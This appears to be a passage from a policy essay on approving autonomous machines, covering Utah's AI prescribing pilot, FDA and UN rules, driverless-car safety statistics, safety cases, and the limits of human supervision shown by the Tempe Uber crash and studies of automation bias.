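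The board and the office met in public on 18 June. According to the minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026), board member James Sutton complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". That fairly describes a sandbox. The legislature had voted for a general power to test AI, which is a kind of societal sign-off, but never voted on whether software should prescribe. The two bodies have since formed a joint working group, which they will need because the office has asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals for healthcare pilots. After seven months, Doctronic's renewals were still in phase one, with a doctor approving each one.

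### UpDoc and ADVOCATE

UpDoc took the federal route that Doctronic had avoided, and in June 2026 the FDA cleared its software for a narrow set of actions. An earlier trial by UpDoc's founders shows how tight such limits can be. In 2023 Ashwin Nayak, Sharif Vakili and colleagues tested a voice assistant on 32 people with type 2 diabetes who were starting or adjusting a daily insulin injection. A doctor prescribed the insulin and chose the rules for changing the dose. The assistant asked for each day's blood sugar reading and used those rules to tell the patient how much to inject.

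Patients with the assistant typically reached a suitable dose in 15 days, while most of those under ordinary care hadn't reached one when the trial ended after eight weeks. By then, 13 of 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with four of 16 without it. The trial was far too small to reveal rare harms, but a regulator could list every dose change the rules allow and check each one in advance. Doctronic's chatbot decides whether a whole treatment is still suitable, across about 190 drugs, and nobody could list every case it might have to handle.

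The US government is also funding a broader programme, ADVOCATE, to develop AI agents that manage heart disease. The programme, run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to build one agent that deals directly with patients around the clock, including on their medication, and a second AI that supervises the first. It is seeking FDA authorisation, so the agents would have to go through premarket review, which the Utah pilot has so far not done.

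An AI supervisor works without fatigue and could check every decision, which no hospital could afford to have doctors do. It is less useful if it learned from data similar to that of the system it supervises, because both may then miss the same things. ADVOCATE would need to show that the two fail independently, as with an aircraft's backup systems.

### The FDA considers competence tests

In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency proposes to judge their risk on two scales. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes these as how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber supports the idea but wants refinements. If the agency adopts it, independence would count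 explicitly in the review of a device, perhaps for the first time. A machine that acts alone would have to meet a higher standard than one that advises, even if both made the same recommendations.

The FDA is also considering whether some devices should prove their competence at clinical tasks much as doctors do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for licensing AI in a similar way. An exam suits a general-purpose chatbot better than a list of approved actions, because nobody can write such a list. But medical exams work for people partly because anyone who passes has also spent years on wards and can use common sense in situations the exam didn't cover. An AI might pass and still fail at something no examiner thought to test in a human. Utah's long-term ideas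 include a supervised "digital residency" after FDA evaluation, which would at least test the AI on real patients.

In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a device that does a doctor's job does not fit clearly under either system. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over such devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health providers and companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its paper by November.

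In September, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported that the FDA, as an experiment, is letting four companies, Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind, offer their products to patients without standard marketing authorisation if they send it data on the results. Critics object that the companies largely set their own safety limits. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how quickly the FDA could identify a bad product from the data. A glucose sensor produces hundreds of readings a day that someone can check. Limbic and SonderMind work in mental health, where a patient who gets worse may stop using the service, leaving the company with a record of the departure but not the decline.

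## How safe is safe enough, and what can be shown in advance

To approve a machine in advance, a regulator needs a safety threshold and a way to tell whether the machine meets it. Aviation officials chose a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, and the FDA agreed minimum scores for IDx-DR before its trial began. Driverless cars are a harder case. Regulators can compare them with the record of human drivers, but the cars have to cover an enormous distance before anyone can measure their death rate.

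### Thresholds a regulator can set

A regulator can set a maximum failure rate without considering how well people do the same job. This works for airliners because designers can add backups and passengers expect almost perfect safety. Applied to cars, the aviation limit would rule out every human driver. In 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, according to RAND. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is roughly 270 deaths per billion hours of driving.

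A more modest requirement is that the machine be at least as safe as the average human driver. This comparison is easy to state because governments already count road deaths and estimate miles driven. But drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers cause a large share of the deaths and make the average worse, so a sober, attentive driver would be in more danger after handing control to a car that only matched the average.

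Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, requiring authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for people. Driving below it is careless driving, and driving far below it is dangerous driving. The draft statement of safety principles spells out the standard in ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the expected behaviour into five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Comments closed on 9 September.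 Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that ministers will also use the principles to evaluate fleets each year and expect the full framework by late 2027.

The same section of the Act also requires the principles to aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without the cars. This test covers deaths across the whole country, including any that occur because people travel more or switch from trains to cars.

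The vaguest threshold is the absence of unreasonable risk, which the United Nations rules of 2026 combine with a comparison to a competent and careful human driver. Under an EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex), the maker's documents should likewise show that the system is free of unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users. Whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on how large it is and how easily the maker could reduce it, so the threshold can rise as technology improves, but nobody knows in advance exactly where it lies. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, notes that US officials have mostly applied the idea to defects in cars already on sale.

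In a December 2024 survey of American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. A regulator can't infer from these results how many deaths people would accept while waiting for cars that met the stricter standard.

### One car under different tests

Suppose that for every billion miles driven, average human drivers kill six people in vehicles and four pedestrians, careful and competent drivers kill three and two, and new driverless cars kill one and six. The table gives deaths for every billion miles of human driving that the new cars replace.

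| Test | Limit | New car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death per billion hours, at 25 mph | 0.04 | 7 | Fails |
| Average human driver | 10 | 7 | Passes |
| Careful and competent driver | 5 | 7 | Fails |
| Fewer deaths overall, if people travel as before | 10 | 7 | Passes |
| Fewer deaths overall, if the cars also attract 600 million extra miles | 10 | 11.2 | Fails |
| No more pedestrian deaths than before | 4 | 6 | Fails |
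| No unreasonable risk | No number | 7 | Depends on what the maker could have done |

The extra miles in the fifth row come from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or taken a train on which nobody dies. Each mile is safer than a human-driven one, but there are so many more miles that total deaths rise. Conversely, a car slightly less safe than the average driver could still save lives if most of its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk.

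The new car saves three lives per billion miles, but it would fail Koopman's condition that no identifiable group should face a substantially higher risk, because pedestrian deaths rise by half. Without the word "substantially", the condition would rule out the car even if pedestrian deaths rose only from 4 to 4.1, which would give up almost five lives to save a tenth of one.

A regulator will only notice such a shift if the approval tests include enough pedestrians. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, objected to a draft of the EU's approval procedures because the tests concentrated on how automated cars dealt with other vehicles, even though the draft allowed the cars into cities, where pedestrians and cyclists are common.

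### Measuring a careful driver

A court applies the "competent and careful driver" standard to one person's driving on one occasion, with witnesses and perhaps a video, but a regulator has to apply it to a fleet that hasn't yet carried a passenger. In February comments on the draft UN rules, Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a lobby group for most carmakers selling in the United States, both complained that nobody had said how to measure whether a driver is competent and careful. The Alliance wanted to leave the phrase out of binding rules until researchers can quantify it, while Consumer Reports wanted regulators to add the missing criteria.

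Crash statistics can't easily provide a death rate for careful drivers. Police often record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Researchers therefore have to estimate the rate, and their estimate depends on how much driving they assume is careless.

A proposed UN guidance note, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers choose how to show that an automated driving system is safe enough. They can compare it with a reference driver, check it against specified behaviour, or combine the two, and the note does not presume that any of these is better. Manufacturers must explain how they applied their chosen method, including any differences between countries.

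One kind of reference driver is a formula for how quickly a person notices danger and how hard they brake. If a driver who matched the formula couldn't have avoided a collision, the machine doesn't have to avoid it either. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. A person who takes one second to react covers 18 metres before braking and needs about 20 more to stop, so the collision counts as unavoidable. A machine that brakes after 0.3 seconds could stop in about 25 metres. A regulator who required only human performance would approve a machine that hit the pedestrian even though it could have stopped.

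The formula also starts too late, because a careful driver who saw children playing beside the road would slow down before any of them stepped out. The British themes include anticipating hazards, which is closer to what people mean by careful driving but much harder to reduce to a reaction time.

### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a machine fails at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without failing is e^(−rn). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs n to be so large that a machine failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

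e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to American roads. To support a claim that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

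All that driving would show only that the car was no worse than the average human. Showing an improvement takes longer, because the tester has to tell two small numbers apart. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a car that is 20% safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer car about 44, a gap just wide enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. Even then, a car that really was 20% safer would fail the test about half the time, because its death count would be slightly too high by chance. The paper also criticizes RAND and two companies for using a bell curve that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error is minor with 44 deaths but would matter in a test with two or three.

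Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, says RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. That would raise the 275 million miles by about 9%, which hardly affects the argument.

The formula has more serious weaknesses. It assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive in service, but 275 million miles on dry motorways are little evidence of how safely it will drive in a city in the rain. Strictly, the count should also restart after every software update, unless someone can show that the change didn't affect safety.

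In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock had overlooked earlier work in aerospace. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had shown that testing couldn't measure the reliability of life-critical flight software. For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the formula gives 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One computer running continuously would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 would need about 34.

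Butler and Finelli also examined combining programs written by separate teams, which does not avoid the need for long testing. If three such programs each failed once in a thousand hours, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in only one hour in a billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so independence can't be assumed. Confirming it at that level would require testing the combination for about as long as a single program with the same target.

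Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore can't support a claim about a billion hours unless the assessor has some other reason for confidence, such as knowledge of how the program works.

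### Machines that act only in emergencies

The safety of a machine that acts only in emergencies is best measured by how often it fails per emergency. By the same formula, it would have to handle about 3,000 emergencies without a failure to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000. Garmin's Autoland took more than five years to encounter its first emergency, so waiting for 3,000 would take centuries.

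Such machines can also act when they shouldn't. Needless braking or a false Autoland activation can happen on any ordinary journey, so normal use provides evidence of how often they occur. If the aim is less than one false emergency stop in 10 million miles, 30 million miles without one are enough to show this. There can therefore be good evidence that a system seldom interferes needlessly while almost nobody knows whether it will work when needed.

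Defibrillator makers partly avoid this problem because they can test their software on recordings of real heart rhythms that cardiologists have already labelled. The recording stays the same whatever the software decides. Road recordings are less useful. If the automated car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the driver behind and the pedestrian in front would have behaved differently too, so the rest of the recording no longer applies and testers have to invent what those people would have done.

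### How regulators fill the gap

Simulation lets a tester skip the uneventful miles. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 miles, and the system causes a death in one such event in 100,000. That is one death per billion miles, and showing a rate that low on the road would take 3 billion miles without a death. A simulator could run just the 300,000 cut-ins expected over that distance. But the risk estimate depends equally on how often cut-ins happen and how often they cause a death. If dangerous cut-ins really happen once in 2,000 miles, the true risk is five times as high. The estimate also leaves out any danger that nobody thought to simulate.

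Track tests use a real car, with dummies in place of people. They are too slow to cover many situations, but a tester can repeat some simulated events on a track to check the simulator's physics. Road tests then show whether the list of test situations was missing a common one.

Testers can also count events that are more frequent than deaths, such as hard braking, near misses or injuries. Driverless Future puts the rate of injury and fatal crashes at 56 per 100 million miles, so 5.4 million miles without such a crash would support the claim of matching that rate. This is about a fiftieth of the distance needed for deaths, but the result applies to deaths only if they fall in proportion to injuries. A cautious car might have far fewer minor crashes in slow traffic and still fail to detect a stopped lorry at high speed, so its injury figures could look excellent until the first deaths occurred.

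Operating limits reduce what a maker has to show. A maker that keeps its cars out of snow and off motorways needn't show that they can handle either. The cars must then be compared with people driving in the same conditions. People are also safer on slow, dry streets, so a car that beats the national average there may only be as safe as a human driver. The car must also recognise when it is about to leave its limits, and stop safely if it can't go on.

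None of these methods is enough by itself, so regulators need a way to combine them. One way is a safety case, in which the maker states a claim, such as that the car will give way to pedestrians at crossings. The maker then breaks the claim into smaller ones about detection, prediction and braking, and gives evidence for each. This lets a reader see which claims rest on tests, which on simulation and which on engineering judgement. Much of the value comes from finding where the evidence doesn't fully support the claim.

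### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two versions of rules built around the safety case. One is a global technical regulation, which serves as a model for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Each country decides how much of it to make law. The other is a UN regulation, numbered 185 in draft, for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals.

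A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave too early a date for this regulation when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

In January the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, listed the main parts of the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Industry comments and legal summaries give more detail on what the maker has to provide and how officials check it.

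| What the maker provides | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|
| A safety management system, covering how the company finds and controls risks from design to retirement | Audits the system |
| Results from simulation, track tests and road tests | Assesses whether the test methods are credible, especially the simulator |
| A safety case, with a description of the car and its operating limits | Reviews the argument and evidence, and can run confirmatory tests |
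| A plan for monitoring the cars in use, and a data recorder in each car | Receives reports after launch |

The audit examines the company more than the car. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, officials verify that the company's safety policy includes evidence of commitment to safety and describes how the company engages staff in a "culture of safety". A careless company could write such a policy too, so the audit's value depends on the auditors' access to engineers and records. The simulation checks are more concrete. They cover even the qualifications of the people who run the simulator, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers excessive.

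To pass, the car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, obey traffic rules and be free of unreasonable risk, but it receives no overall score. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, confirms that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group acknowledged this in March, explaining that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

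The requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" does sound absolute. Carmakers objected that no driver can promise that, because some hazards are hidden and cars need distance to stop. But a crash during testing may not end an application. A proposal that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists among the draft guidance would require the carmaker to find the cause. If the automated system had contributed, the carmaker would also have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

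The drafters have also left open how much testing is enough. An April revision of the guidance removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size in tests of what a car does when it can't continue. Makers would instead explain why they chose their scenarios and how they settled on the number. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that without a benchmark for "sufficient" scenarios, testing could go on indefinitely. Testing could also end too soon. Two authorities might disagree about the same safety case. Because countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, a maker would then have reason to apply to the more lenient authority.

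Still, a pass mark on a fixed set of tests might have been worse. Engineers would have tuned their cars to the published tests, and the drafters would have had to guess which situations matter most for machines that hardly existed when drafting began. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warns against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology". It expects the real test to come from experience on the road.

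### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for certifying neural networks against a numerical limit on failures. A public authority first decides how often the system may fail (δ) and under what disturbances it must keep working (ε). A tester then estimates the failure rate by sampling, without needing to see inside the network. The system passes only if the upper limit of the estimate is no higher than δ.

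Their example is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many altered copies, with added glare, lens scratches or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the network's confidence score for the wrong answer it rated most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, the curve gives the chance that the network will choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

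The estimates came within 1% of the true values on a small, 300-neuron network for aircraft collision avoidance, where an exact count was possible. They took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. Levy and Perl don't report results from a real braking system.

The method assumes that the disturbances in ε match those on the road, that the samples are representative and that the bell curve is accurate far from its centre. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also exclude deliberate attacks and situations unlike those the authority specified. For language models, simple typing errors often produce scores that don't fit the bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds.

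There are further problems with their example. They set δ at one failure in a billion hours, and a billionth lies about six standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, where a sample of a few thousand has no points to show whether the curve still fits. They calculate the margin for error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from the truth. To get the margin down to t with a chance α of being wrong, the tester needs

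n = ln(1/α)/(2t²) images.

With t at one in a billion and α at 1%, n is about 2.3 billion billion. A computer that checked a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to check that many. The tester would also have to convert the failure rate per image into a rate per hour, which depends on how many images the car processes and how often one mistake leads to the next.

The procedure starts from correctly classified images, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses even without any disturbance. A network that failed to detect one pedestrian in a hundred on a clear day could still appear very robust on the other 99. The certificate could therefore support one claim within a safety case, at a far less demanding failure rate, but it couldn't replace the rest of the case.

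The first stage is the stronger half of the proposal. Levy and Perl want the authority to choose δ in public before anyone tests the machine, through a process it can defend to the people who bear the risk. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. People could object to a published number more easily than to a phrase such as "unreasonable risk".

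### When the maker writes the argument

The usual objection to a safety case is that the company seeking approval writes it. The company chooses the claims, the evidence and their order, and it has an incentive to leave out tests that went badly. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Manufacturers and officials had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe already. They set out to document that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for hazards. The company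 hired as independent adviser endorsed the work without checking it properly.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the maker has to write the first draft because nobody else knows the design well enough. Other forms of approval also depend on the maker's evidence, as the FAA's approval of MCAS did. A safety case for MCAS would at least have stated "pilots will respond within four seconds" as a claim that needed support. Reviewers can challenge a stated claim, and a regulator can refuse approval until the maker answers.

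This reply works only if someone capable does the attacking. The UN rules call for an independent review, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft didn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. The industry would like to use its own staff, with enough separation from the design team, to protect trade secrets and avoid a shortage of reviewers. It also argues that no government yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules require. If that is right, it is at least as good a reason to pay for more capable regulators as to trust the manufacturers.

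Confirmatory tests offer a more direct check, particularly if the maker doesn't know in advance what they will contain. The draft guidance lets assessors test inside the operating limits, at their edge or beyond them, both in simulation and on a road. But it suggests drawing the scenarios partly from the safety case, and those scenarios would miss whatever the maker overlooked. Assessors would learn more from scenarios based on other sources, such as crash records, complaints about rival systems, or what they find by driving the car themselves, as when the Dutch vehicle authority tested Tesla's software. They could also ask the maker for every test the system failed during development and what the engineers changed afterwards.

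## Human supervision as a step before full automation

Since no test or safety case can fully predict how a machine will behave in use, regulators often allow it into service with a person watching. Doctors in Utah check each prescription renewal that Doctronic's chatbot recommends, and the King Air's pilots sat ready to switch Autoland off. The supervisor is there to catch errors before they hurt anyone, provide evidence of how often the machine errs, and bear legal responsibility. A person can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. For example, a driver who falls asleep in a test car can't catch or report errors, but a court can still convict them.

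### What a supervisor needs

To catch errors, a supervisor needs enough time, the right information, the skill and authority to take over, and attention. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators could override the automatic system but lacked the information to do so well. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that the system had correctly started.

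The pilots of Air France Flight 447 lacked the skill they needed when the automation handed control back to them in 2009. They failed to recover from a stall, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had flown for a significant time only in highly automated Airbuses, and people lose skills when a machine does the work for them. Supervisors also need the authority to intervene, which an off switch alone doesn't give them. Elish notes that the management climate at Three Mile Island may have kept workers from acting on their doubts about safety.

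### Why a person can't veto a one-second response

The fatal crash of Uber's test car in Tempe in 2018 shows how little time a human supervisor can have to approve an automated decision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact (early accounts said 1.3), when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour. The car then had about two metres more than it needed to stop, so a person would have had roughly a tenth of a second to approve or veto the braking.

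Nobody can veto a decision that quickly. A veto takes longer than a reflex because the supervisor has to work out whether the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the supervisor takes half a second to hear an alert and look up, another half second to judge the machine's decision, and 0.3 seconds to press a button. The total is 1.3 seconds, even with a hurried judgement.

Uber had nonetheless built a pause for human intervention into its car. When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second so it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator during that second, in which the car travelled about 19 metres. If braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the system only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

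An attentive driver could still have helped by watching the road instead of waiting for the machine. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, ahead in the next lane. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. A supervisor can therefore help by watching independently and spotting danger before the machine does, even when there is no time to approve the machine's emergency response.

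### Experiments on attention and trust

It is hard to observe a machine independently when it nearly always works. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on the problem. In a 1993 experiment they discuss, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed only about a third of its failures, while those whose system's reliability kept changing noticed about four-fifths. Volunteers who only had to watch for failures caught nearly all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts had the same problem and that simple practice didn't solve it.

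People also miss more failures when failures are rare. The NTSB points out that a better system therefore makes its operator more likely to become complacent. This is a serious problem for staged approval, because supervision weakens as the machine approaches the reliability that would justify removing the supervisor.

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether clinicians accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who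 received sound advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The effect is large given that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

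| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right or wrong: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the machine was wrong, either by following it or by making some other mistake. Both experiments included far more machine errors than a regulator would tolerate in a real product. Rarer errors would probably be harder to catch, although doctors may take more care with real patients than with test cases.

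Not every study finds such deference. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less, but it contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found reports of excessive reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, while in others clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI too much, which also makes human supervision a weaker safeguard.

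Deferring to a machine can also be sensible. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, the feedback helps overall unless it is wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. But the same deference that helped readers when the AI was right made them worse at catching its mistakes.

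### Who answered for the Tempe crash

Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming video for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while a television show played on the first.

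Uber had made such inattention more likely. It had sent test cars along that route about 50,000 times, and five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor, while driving themselves. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

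The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

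Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. She doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The public largely blamed the machine, because investigators had traced the fault to its software before the accidents became widely known. The operator is most likely to be blamed just after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the design.

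Vasquez probably could have prevented the crash if she had been watching, which makes her an imperfect example, but her guilt doesn't show that the arrangement was reasonable. Uber asked one person to stay alert for hours beside a machine that usually needed no help, and it could have discovered that this wasn't working. A regulator that accepts supervision as a way to keep someone responsible may be putting that responsibility on the person least able to change the machine.

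Elish also sees a gap in certification. Under the rules she cites, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not pilots can do so in that time. If the handover fails, the equipment has still met its standard, and only the pilot seems to have failed. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB wanted states to require a plan for managing inattentive operators before allowing a test. Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

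### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human supervision can do harm even when officials follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people can't perform the required oversight, yet the policies make flawed systems look acceptable because an agency can answer any complaint by saying that a human makes the final decision.

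Some policies try to avoid this by requiring "meaningful" oversight, in which the person understands the system and is free to overrule it. Green argues that even under these conditions, people still defer to bad advice and often overrule good advice. He was writing about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, where officials have minutes or days, far longer than the supervisors of emergency machines have. Even that may not be enough time, since he told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

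Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt it. This form of societal sign-off puts the burden of proof on anyone who offers a human supervisor as a safeguard.

One reply is that better interfaces can make supervisors more effective. One method, cognitive forcing, requires people to record their own answer before seeing the machine's. Green accepts it as a partial remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested another approach in 2026. Its 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT, which gave seriously wrong advice in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. That half scored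 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The traffic light's colour came from the average rating of three other language models, so the improvement came partly from adding more models, and it isn't clear how much the doctors contributed. If software can flag doubtful advice that reliably, it might also be able to withhold the advice without a doctor's help. Explanations are less dependable than the traffic light. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

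Another reply is to send people only the cases that need human review. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a supervisor who skims all 1,000 catches six. If the machine instead passes on the 100 cases it rates least certain, and these contain 12 of the errors, a supervisor who spends ten times as long on each might catch nine. But nobody reviews the other eight errors, which are in cases the machine rated more certain. Selective escalation also needs time for a handover. Google gave up on a car that would drive itself except in the hardest situations, because it didn't think it could reasonably solve the handover problem.

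A regulator can also gather evidence without having anyone supervise the machine. People do the job as usual while the machine records what it would have done, and assessors later compare both with what turned out to be right. Since the people never see the machine's answer, they can't defer to it. Like testing on recordings, this method suits reading heart rhythms and X-rays better than driving.

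### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

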